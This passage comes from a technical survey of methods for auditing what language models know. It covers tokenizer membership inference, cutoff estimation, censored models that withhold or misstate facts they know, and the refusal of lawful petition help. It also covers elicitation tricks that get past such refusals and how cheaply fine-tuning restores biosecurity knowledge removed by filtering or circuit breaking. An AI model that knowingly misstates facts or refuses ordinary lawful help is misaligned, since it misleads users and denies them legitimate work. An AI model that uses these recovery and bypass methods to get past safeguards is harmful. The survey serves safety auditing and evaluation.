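The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that has its own token in GPT-2's tokenizer. GPT-J and Phi-2 use that tokenizer but were trained on different text, and both failed to repeat the name. GPT-2 did not have this problem.

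This is one of the few probes that can give positive evidence that a model hardly saw a string. But it works only for strings that have their own token, and the name of a rare pathogen would usually be split into several. An under-trained token can also be a leftover from the tokenizer's merges. "TheNitrome" is under-trained in GPT-2 because the tokenizer has a longer token for "TheNitromeFan", so the shorter token seldom appears even if its text does.

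A model's weights can also hint at the kind of text it was trained on. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) analyses the final layer of several models, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each token. One of the strongest patterns in Gemma-2-2B grouped tokens with the long *s* used in English printing before the nineteenth century. Miyashita concludes that Google trained the model on many digitised old books. But Land and Bartolo found that under-trained tokens also cluster together in this layer, so the pattern could instead mean that the tokenizer's training data included many old books and the model's included few.

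### Membership inference on tokenizers

Companies that charge by the token often publish their tokenizers so that customers can check the count. Auditors can therefore examine a model's tokenizer even when its weights are secret. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) used published vocabularies to guess whether a tokenizer was trained on a particular website.

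An auditor can train many comparison tokenizers, some with a website's text and some without it, and identify the tokens that appear only when the text is included. The auditor then counts how many of these tokens the audited model's tokenizer has. Tokenizers take little compute to train, so the auditor can measure the false-positive rate, which is impractical for a large model.

In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), Jain, Upman and Gowda explain why rare tokens are the most informative about whether a website was in a tokenizer's training data. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences to get its own token. A string that occurs 50,000 times elsewhere gets one with or without the website, but a string that occurs 950 times elsewhere and 100 times on the website gets one only if the website was included. Their test therefore measures how much of a website's text consists of tokens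 that are rare among the comparison tokenizers.

Both teams used websites from C4 and measured performance with the AUC, the chance that an included website scores higher than an excluded one. Random guessing gives 0.5. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the method from Tong and colleagues reached 0.771 and the newer method reached 0.875. With a vocabulary of 80,000, the figures were 0.693 and 0.750. The newer method needs 8 to 20 comparison tokenizers instead of 96.

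At a false-positive rate of 1%, the newer test detected 37% of the included websites when the tokenizer had the largest vocabulary. It detected 24% with the smallest vocabulary, where the older method did slightly better. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a website was absent. A positive result is evidence only about the tokenizer's training text, which may differ from the model's. A developer might train the tokenizer first and filter the corpus afterwards, or reuse an older tokenizer, as GPT-J's developers did. If the weights are available, an auditor can check whether the website's rare tokens are also under-trained. If they are, the model probably saw little of the text that produced them.

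### Estimating when a model's knowledge ends

A reported cutoff date is a claim that the training data contains nothing written later. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish this date from the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that best matches what the model learned. A model can have a different effective cutoff for each source.

To estimate a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured how well each model predicted every version and took the month with the best average prediction as the cutoff. For three models trained on the Pile, this was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. For RedPajama, it was in 2019, although its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. They found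 that new crawls of the web contain many old pages and that deduplication often fails to remove slightly different versions of an article, so the old versions can outnumber the new one.

The same method exposed leakage from a source that was meant to be excluded entirely. FalconRW's corpus left out Wikipedia's own site, but the model still best predicted Wikipedia pages as they stood around January 2020. Cheng and colleagues searched the public part of the corpus and found Wikipedia text that other sites had copied.

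This method needs the model's probabilities. For models that return only answers, *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looks for dates at which accuracy suddenly falls. It also counts refusals.

| Model | Cutoff declared by developer | Measured falls in accuracy | Refusals before the first fall | Refusals after the last fall |
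| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 5.9% | 32.2% |

Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. High refusal rates are also a problem, because a model may decline to discuss recent events that were in its training data.

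Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the two drops for Claude Sonnet 4 may reflect separate stages of training. But their results also show a drop in late February 2023 for models from Google, Mistral and Moonshot, and four companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same week. A change in question difficulty, or in how much people wrote about the events, seems a more likely cause.

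Model size also affects the estimate. Accuracy fell in May 2024 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, three months before the declared cutoff, and in January 2024 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The smaller model answered few questions well even for earlier years, so its positive control was weak. The choice of facts can shift the estimate too. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested versions of OLMo 2 on 18 facts that change regularly. Some answers were current as of the model's cutoff in about 2023, while others were years out of date.

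Measured cutoffs are most useful when the developer has declared none. *HindsightBench* (2026) estimated December 2024 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose developer doesn't report a date. When there is a declared date, only a later measured cutoff counts against it, since an earlier one may just mean that the model learned little from the last few months of text. DeepSeek's public summary for DeepSeek-V4-Flash gives a date of about May 2025 for some of its data, while *Re-Search* (2026) cites an outside estimate of July 2025. The two-month difference could come from error in the estimate or from newer data that the summary doesn't cover. Questions about minor events in June and July 2025 would help show which, if the model does well on similar questions about April and May.

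## Telling a knowledge gap from a refusal

Claude Sonnet 4 refused nearly all of LLMLagBench's questions about the most recent events. A refusal doesn't show whether the model had read about the event, and neither does a wrong answer. An auditor who gets either has to consider four possible states of the model:

- **Gap.** The model never learned the fact.
- **Withholding.** The model knows the fact and declines to state it.
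- **Misstatement.** The model knows the fact and states something else.
- **False lesson.** The model learned something false in place of the fact.

A refusal doesn't prove that the model could have answered, because a developer can filter a subject out of the corpus and also train the model to decline questions about it. A model trained on both a true and a false account of an event may repeat whichever one better fits the wording of the question.

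The states should still produce different patterns when an auditor varies the test:

| Test | Gap | Withholding | Misstatement | False lesson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording the question | Fails every time | Some wordings get the true answer | Some wordings get the true answer | Same false answer |
| Changing the language | Fails in every language | Often answers in one language and declines in another | Often true in one language and false in another | False at least in the language that taught it |
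| Repeating the question | Varied guesses | Refusals, with an occasional correct answer | A mixture of true and false answers | Same false answer |
| Comparing answer probabilities | True answer no likelier than plausible alternatives | True answer clearly likelier | True answer likelier in some contexts | False answer likelier |
| Examining internal signals | Often signs of an unfamiliar name | Familiar name and signs of refusal | Familiar name and signs that the statement is false | Familiar name, with no sign that the statement is false |

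Repeating the question takes little effort, but auditors often do it too few times. If a model declines nine times in ten, five attempts will all end in refusal 59% of the time (0.9^5), but fifty attempts will do so only 0.5% of the time.

### Censored models as a test case

To check whether these tests work, researchers need models that hide facts the researchers can verify elsewhere. Models from Chinese developers are a natural example because they often refuse or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which foreign sources describe in detail. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that China requires AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability.

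Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, measured how much censored models know. They generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong and Xinjiang, and had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answer each one five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to adjust their methods and 90 for the test. For the correct answers, they collected over 1,500 facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, and had another model verify them.

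They tried several classes of method on two Qwen3 models:

- telling the model to be honest
- showing it truthful answers on other subjects
- changing the format, so that the model continues a text instead of replying as an assistant
- training it further on general examples of honesty
- altering its internal activity directly

They then took the two most effective methods that need no access to the weights and tried them on three larger models. The table shows the share of facts each model stated over ten answers per question. A fact counts as stated if more answers gave it correctly than contradicted it.

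| Model | Stated when asked normally | Contradicted when asked normally | Stated with the most effective method | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 22.2% | 85.9% | Truthful examples |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5% | 43.8% | 73.2% | Honesty training |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 24.8% | 92.0% | Truthful examples |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 30.8% | 91.7% | Changed format |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 32.2% | 80.5% | Changed format |

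GPT-4.1 mini stated 97.8% of the facts about the censored subjects. When asked normally, DeepSeek-R1 failed to state about 74% of them, but it stated roughly nine-tenths of those when given truthful examples on other subjects. Neither the examples nor the honesty training covered the censored subjects, so they couldn't have taught the models these facts. Most of the missing answers were therefore due to withholding or misstatement, not knowledge gaps.

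A cooperative model might guess some of the facts, such as that mourners light candles to remember the dead. Testing a control model that had never read about these subjects would show how many of the facts can be guessed. The percentages also don't apply to questions about Chinese politics in general, because Casademunt and colleagues selected questions that tended to produce false answers. They expect that, on questions a model always refuses, removing its general tendency to refuse would largely end the censorship.

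Some of the methods seem to work by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest. Filling the conversation with ordinary, unrelated exchanges also made answers more truthful, as did further training on a standard set of chat examples. An auditor can therefore learn something from crude changes to the test.

The same study suggests how to distinguish misstatement from a false lesson. The researchers showed each Qwen3 model its own earlier answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its untruthful answers and 8% of its truthful ones as inaccurate. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking flagged 96% and 29%, respectively. A model that had learned only the false version should accept it as true, so these results point to misstatement. Asking the smaller model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate worked badly,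 because it reported an inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

### Answers that depart from the reasoning

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an auditor can compare the two. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked it to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material that China has censored. Four requests returned an error message and eight returned nothing. In another 72 cases, words from the topic appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Qiu and colleagues report this as 11.1% of valid answers, but 72 is 11.1% of all 646 requests and 11.4% of the 634 that received a reply.

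If a model's reasoning mentions a topic but its answer leaves it out, that is good evidence of suppression but weaker evidence of knowledge. The question already named the topic, so the model could repeat it in its reasoning without knowing anything about the event. To rule out a gap, an auditor should look in the reasoning for correct details that the question did not supply.

None of the 20 uncensored comparison subjects, such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage, lost all its topic words. With only 20 subjects, this result would occur about one time in ten even if 11% of uncensored subjects lost all their topic words. The overall comparison is more convincing, because answers on censored subjects kept significantly fewer topic words than answers on uncensored ones.

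The 12 errors and blank replies are weak evidence of what the model knows, because a filter outside the model may have produced them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes behaviour trained into DeepSeek-R1's weights from behaviour enforced by an external filter. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) look for identical refusals to clearly different questions, which suggest a preset message. When the weights are public, an auditor can run the model independently to avoid the company's external filters.

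### Mapping the subjects a model avoids

A failed answer is easier to interpret if the auditor knows which subjects the model avoids. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds them. The program starts from a generic sensitive subject, gets the model to name related ones, and uses each as a new starting point. It then tests every subject with six requests and counts it as forbidden if the model declines at least half.

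The program was tested on Tulu 3, an open model with public safety training data covering 36 topics. The abstract reports that the program found 31 of them, but the results table adds up to 30. Asking the model directly to list its forbidden topics found 28. The program was more useful on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, where it found politically sensitive subjects that direct asking had missed.

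A map of refusals doesn't show where a model gives slanted or false answers instead. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked several generations of Qwen 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen3-8B refused four, and two later Qwen3.5 models refused none. But a judging model gave the Qwen3.5 answers the maximum score for pro-government slant. Sixteen questions and one automated judge are too little evidence to measure the size of the change, but an audit that counted only refusals would have rated the newer models as more open.

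Changing one detail of a question can show that missing knowledge isn't the reason for a refusal. Frank found that GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 sensitive questions in English and refused 3 of 16 in Chinese. Liu, Yu and colleagues asked four Chinese-developed models for help with lawful political activities, such as organising a petition. The models refused 86% of requests that named Chinese cities and 24% of otherwise identical requests that named foreign cities. A model that can help organise a petition abroad evidently knows how petitions work, so a knowledge gap is a poor explanation for its refusal to help with one in China.

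The team also found that the models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for example by redirecting the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. An auditor working in Chinese should therefore count deflections as well as refusals.

### Text that disappeared before the crawl

Censorship can also affect a model before its developer does anything. If the authorities have an article deleted before a crawler reaches it, the text never enters the corpus, and the developer can truthfully say that no filter removed it. The model may then have a gap if no other account survives, or learn something false if only the official account does.

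In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report finding state-coordinated media in open training corpora. In an experiment they describe in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, adding more Chinese state-coordinated text to the training data led to more pro-government answers. They also found that models answer more favourably about governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. A slanted answer may therefore come from pretraining, even if the developer never trained the model to avoid the subject.

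The compilers of China's curated training corpus may also remove text. *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) introduces the September 2026 version, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0. Cowhig presumes that it adds Chinese books, magazine articles and government documents, and supposes that ideologically suspect material "may be filtered out", but gives no count or sample of removed documents. If a subject is missing from the corpus, the compilers may have rejected text about it, or censors may have deleted that text earlier.

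A model may also know about subjects missing from this corpus, because developers can add other data. Foreign websites describe the Tiananmen protests at length, and DeepSeek-R1 had evidently learned many of the facts about its censored subjects somewhere. Knowledge gaps are more likely for events that only Chinese sources recorded, such as a local protest whose few online reports soon disappeared.

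Several kinds of evidence would help separate missing text from post-training:

- **The base model.** If the version from before post-training states the fact, the text was not missing.
- **Models from other countries.** Noels and colleagues cite a finding that Western models avoid subjects banned in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, the mainland's standard script, but not in Traditional Chinese. Western developers have little reason to train for that difference, so the training text is a likelier cause. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked 145 political questions and found that a model's country of origin mattered more than the language of the question. That suggests that developers' choices matter too, but the choice of pretraining data is one of them. The study is observational and doesn't establish a cause.
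- **Matched events.** An auditor can use an archive of deleted articles to write questions about events that foreign media covered and events that they did not. Uncensored local events of similar obscurity can serve as a positive control. If the model knows about everything except the censored events with no foreign coverage, missing text is a good explanation.
- **The corpus.** If the developer shares it, the auditor can search for surviving accounts in several languages.

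The matched events would probably be the most useful evidence, because post-training for censorship should affect famous events at least as much as obscure ones.

### Signals for known and unknown names

If a model has an internal signal for what it knows, an auditor might be able to identify a gap without relying on its answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. They sorted films, songs, cities and athletes by whether the model could recall facts about them, and found that some features responded mainly to names the model knew and others to names it did not.

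When the researchers strengthened an unknown-name feature, the model refused questions about known names, and strengthening a known-name feature made it invent facts about unknown names. The features came from the base model but affected refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have reused a signal that pretraining had created.

A model can recognise a person's name but lack a particular fact about them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one that he did not write. Features for a familiar name had apparently suppressed the model's default response that it couldn't answer. A censored model could likewise recognise a protest leader's name but have no information about the protest.

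*HalluSAE* (2026) links features to particular kinds of error, such as wrong numbers and swapped names. These features may help detect a false answer, but they don't show whether the model knows the true one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Such a feature could conceivably come from training on state media or from post-training.

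Internal signals can mislead an auditor. Frank trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise politically sensitive questions from a model's internal activity. The probes were 100% accurate on the 48 questions used to train them, but so were probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, because a probe with thousands of internal values to use can fit any labelling of 48 questions. On questions left out of training, probes trained on the true labels scored 73% to 100%, while those trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%. Only the result on the left-out questions is evidence that the model represents political sensitivity, and even that doesn't show that the model has learned about the events in question.

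An inactive feature is also weak evidence of a knowledge gap. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) identified five political-content features that were sometimes active in a base model. In the post-trained version, all five stayed at zero on all 84 prompts. But that version used only 244 different features across the prompts, compared with 706 in the base model, so post-training may have changed which features the model uses without erasing its knowledge.

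Altering a model's internals can also damage the knowledge the auditor is trying to find. When Frank removed the internal pattern associated with political sensitivity from Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing but substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen. An auditor who saw only the altered model might have concluded that it had never learned about the protests. In the three other models, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, which is little evidence that the technique reliably recovers hidden facts.

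### A decision table

An auditor can use the table below after the model has passed a positive control on similar questions about uncensored subjects.

| Observation | Likeliest state | What else could explain it | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error message or blank reply | Undecided | A filter outside the model | Run the weights directly, if they are public |
| Refusal in every wording and language | Withholding or gap | Training to decline a subject the model never learned | Compare answer probabilities, and question the base model |
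| Correct details in some answers, more often than guessing would produce | Withholding or misstatement | The question supplied the details | Ask for details that no question has mentioned |
| False answer that the model rejects when judging it as another's work | Misstatement | The model rejects every statement on the subject | Mix in true statements |
| Same false answer throughout, which the model accepts as true | False lesson | Thorough post-training | Question the base model, and search the corpus for the false account |
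| Varied wrong answers, with the true answer no likelier than the alternatives | Gap | The fact is harder to recall than those in the control | Try other methods of drawing out knowledge, and measure how quickly the model relearns the fact |

The table's main weakness is that failing to draw out a fact doesn't prove the model lacks it. When Casademunt and colleagues questioned DeepSeek-R1 normally, 49% of the facts never came up in ten answers, whether stated correctly or contradicted. After the researchers showed the model truthful answers on other subjects, only 4% never came up. An auditor who stopped after the first test would have recorded about half the facts as possible gaps, and most of those entries would have been wrong.

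Liu, Yu and colleagues similarly argue that when an automated attempt to get past a refusal fails, it shows only that the search found nothing within its budget. An auditor who reports a gap should therefore list the methods used and how often each one got a comparable model to state facts it certainly knew. Some cases will still be unresolved. The most effective method on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking left 27% of the facts unstated, and the test can't show how many of those the model had ever learned.

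## Restoring missing knowledge after training

A model that lacks a fact at the end of pretraining can still acquire it later. People can train the model further on the missing material, paste the material into the prompt, or give the model a search tool that finds it. The model can also infer the fact from text that the filter correctly kept. A filter may work well against one of these routes and badly against another, so an auditor should test each separately.

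Auditors usually measure how hard it is to restore knowledge through further training by the amount of data, training steps or money a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one. This requires an unfiltered model of the same size and training, which often only the developer has. The auditor also has to decide what counts as a match, because two models can predict biomedical text equally well while one answers far fewer exam questions correctly.

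Some researchers instead fix the amount of further training and measure how much knowledge returns. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used about half a million tokens of the missing material and reported the result as a compute ratio, roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts the missing material as well as an unfiltered model did after 60% of its training. If further training raises the ratio to nearly 1, the knowledge has returned. Fixing the amount of training makes methods easy to compare, but it doesn't show how much knowledge more training would restore.

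### Deep Ignorance

The best-known test on language models is *Deep Ignorance*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and others on data without text about weapons-related biology. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data with more science and instructions.

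The filter first checked documents against a list of about 6,000 terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 relevant papers. The list flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. A classifier could then clear flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The team used the classifier less than this design suggests. In both main versions of the filtered model, they deleted every flagged document from the pretraining data. Only the "weak filter" version used the classifier, and only on the midtraining data, where it reduced the share of data removed to 4.96%. That version's scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline, while the stricter version did slightly worse on a broad test of knowledge.

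The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains small add-on weights to scramble the model's internal activity on text about the dangerous subject without changing it on other text. Before any tampering, the two methods performed similarly. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice biosecurity questions, after the team removed those with obvious shortcuts, while filtering did slightly better on the fill-in version, where it reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

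The team trained each model further on papers of the kind that the exam questions came from, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably behind at the end.

Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles also undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models gained nothing from that training. This could be a useful test of whether knowledge is missing from a model or only suppressed, because it takes little compute and no hazardous text. If unrelated training brings the answers back, the knowledge was probably already in the model.

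EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance* describes the result as resistance rather than robustness, and expects that enough good data would overcome the filter. The 305 million tokens amount to only 0.06% of the models' earlier training data. The paper concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could easily run thousands more, but argues that data is the scarce resource. Making the WMDP datasets and tests, which include the papers used here, cost over $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. That scarcity protects a model only until someone shares such a collection, since others could then get it for almost nothing.

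### Supplying the material in the prompt

The filter gave little protection when the model could read the answer. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it. The small remaining gap may mean that background knowledge helps a model understand an abstract.

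Circuit-broken models often failed to answer correctly even with the abstract in the prompt, so combining circuit breaking with pretraining data filtering gives some protection against both further training and abstracts supplied in the prompt. But no version of the model withstood both together.

How serious this is depends on what the user could have done alone. The paper points out that a person with the same search tool could find and read the same abstract. A document that the user can find but not understand is more worrying. A filtered model with good general science knowledge might explain it, or combine it with twenty others into a plan. The open-book test doesn't measure either ability, since each answer was easy to spot in a single abstract.

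The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. It could give trusted researchers the filtered model connected to a restricted library, and everyone else the model without the library.

### Recovery for 80 dollars

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, several of them from the AI Security Institute, reached a much less reassuring conclusion about a different kind of model in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). Protein language models learn to predict missing amino acids in protein sequences. Biologists use them to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and their broadest removed all viral proteins and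 similar proteins from other organisms.

Filtering worked better as the models grew, preventing most of the improvement on viral proteins with almost no effect on others. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation between predicted mutation effects and laboratory results for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 in a filtered model. For other proteins, the two improved almost equally (0.232 and 0.231).

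But the average hides large differences between viruses. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family whose sequences the unfiltered models had predicted best. The filter barely changed predictions about mutations in the family that includes influenza. An auditor who tested the model only on a mixture of viruses might wrongly conclude that the filter had weakened it on all of them.

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the withheld proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The table converts their results to dollars at the study's price of $4 per GPU-hour.

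| Parameters | Cost to match on predicting viral sequences | Cost to match on predicting effects of mutations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 million and 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1.00 to $1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

The costs are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals. They exclude the work of finding suitable sequences, which Maiwald and colleagues consider reasonable because most of the relevant protein data is public. They also exclude the skill needed to restore the knowledge. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows people down rather than blocking them, and notes that recovering the knowledge has historically taken time and expertise.

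The study is also limited because the team trained each model only once, used one design, and stopped well short of the training that the original models of that design received. Its tests measure skill at predicting properties of viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* provides some independent support for the result. It reports that excluded knowledge can return rapidly in some cases, and that a simple probe of a model's internal activity can find relevant signals without retraining.

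### Why the costs differ so much

"Ten thousand steps" sounds like a strong safeguard and "80 dollars" like a weak one, but they describe similar amounts of computing. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. For the *Deep Ignorance* models, that gives

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 12.6 billion billion operations.

The largest protein model needed between 14 and 24 billion billion operations to recover. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the *Deep Ignorance* training run would cost about $50. They treat this as the price of full recovery, although the filtered models had not caught up by the end of that run. They might well have recovered too with another $50 of training.

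Measured in tokens, the published costs are much further apart. The protein figure here is calculated from the reported computing.

| Study | Missing subject | Parameters | What had to match the unfiltered model | Tokens needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | Exam scores | More than 305 million |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Prediction of viral sequences | 0.8 to 1.3 billion |
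| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | Prediction of Wikipedia's biology articles | 85 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | Prediction of PubMed papers | 0.1 million |

The figure in the last row is probably so low largely because of the comparison model. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their models on educational web pages and measured recovery on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers. Their unfiltered model had no special training on such papers either, so the filtered model could catch up partly by learning how they are written. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had already trained on the same kind of article used in the test. The filter had removed about 137 million tokens of biology, and the filtered model needed 85 million, more than half as many, to catch up.

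How much knowledge appears to be restored also depends on the test. Further training directly improves a model's predictions of similar text or sequences, so prediction scores can recover before the model can recall particular facts. Exam questions often depend on a detail that appears in only one or two papers. Learning one protein sequence also helps a model predict others in the same family, because they share patterns, whereas learning one fact about a laboratory technique seldom reveals another.

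Hazardous text also costs more to obtain than protein sequences, which anyone can download. Someone has to find and select the text, and the $50 estimate for *Deep Ignorance* doesn't include that cost.

Running both kinds of test on the same models would show how much each explanation contributes. EleutherAI has published the *Deep Ignorance* models, so researchers could repeat the training and measure both how well the models predict unseen papers and how many questions they answer.

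It is also unclear whether recovery takes more data in larger models. The larger protein models needed more tokens, but Glarou and Jaggi's filtered language models needed slightly fewer as size increased, from 0.13 million at 113 million parameters to 0.10 million at 1 billion. Roland and colleagues found that a fixed half-million tokens restored less knowledge in larger models, up to 5 billion parameters. But they had also pretrained the larger models on more text, so the half-million tokens were a smaller share of those models' training data.

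### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Shilov and colleagues call their alternative to filtering, in which the developer deletes the weights that learned the target material, selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It works as follows:

1. Reserve a small part of each layer for the target subject. In the Wikipedia experiment this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.
2. When the model reads text labelled as target material, update only the reserved weights.
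3. When it reads text labelled as harmless, switch the reserved weights off, so that the model learns to work without them.
4. Train normally on text with no label.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

As the Spanish experiment showed, the method tolerates missing labels, because unlabelled target text also mostly changes the reserved weights.

The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology. A model filtered to remove biology needed 85 million, and one filtered to remove medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well needed 92 million. A model treated with RMU, a method meant to make a trained model forget, needed only 13 million. SGTM is therefore about as hard to undo as filtering. Part of its resistance may come from the model being slightly less capable overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model whose training they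 had stopped early to match its general ability, and the two relearned biology at the same rate in the later stages.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea by giving each subject a separate module that the developer can switch on or off. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A single training run produced five versions that closely matched five separately filtered models.

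When half of the labels were missing, modules removed more than filtering did, with compute ratios of 0.60 and 0.85 for the switched-off subjects. With complete labels, a simpler method of training the model on filtered text and then training a small add-on for each subject did about as well. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation persists after instruction tuning, which nearly every commercial model goes through.

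These methods train the model on the target material, so a developer can honestly claim that the released weights lack an ability, but not that the material was absent from the data. The complete version of the model also exists somewhere, and anyone who obtains it has the ability without needing to recover it.

### Using the excluded text to make relearning harder

Glarou and Jaggi designed DETER to make a filtered model resist further training. After every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining, DETER takes one step in the opposite direction, which makes the model worse at predicting a batch of medical documents the filter removed. The table gives the number of PubMed tokens, in millions, each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

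| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with DETER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as filtering alone and about nine times as many as token filtering (0.23 million). That is still only 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens, and at the protein study's prices the computing would cost about four cents. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every method they tried failed within the training budget they allowed. The trend with size is promising, but they used a weaker setting for the largest model, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

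DETER also somewhat weakens the model in neighbouring subjects. At 1 billion parameters, the DETER model's loss on correct answers to biology questions was 0.59 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 higher for filtering alone. Wrongly removing a document could do more harm than usual, because the model may then be trained against it. A developer using DETER should also disclose that the model processed some of the excluded documents, even though it was trained against them.

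Training on false information about the excluded subject can backfire. *Deep Ignorance* used Claude to rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and added the results to the midtraining data. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering, and the filtered models' scores on the biosecurity questions often went up. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

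### Unsafe pictures from safe training images

Sometimes a model regains an ability, or never loses it, because it can combine things it was allowed to learn. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, such as violence, nudity and weapons. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to produce unsafe images.

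| Unsafe share of the training images | Unsafe share of the pictures produced |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (the original collection) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1% of each model's pictures were unsafe, so a test with typical requests would have shown no benefit from filtering.

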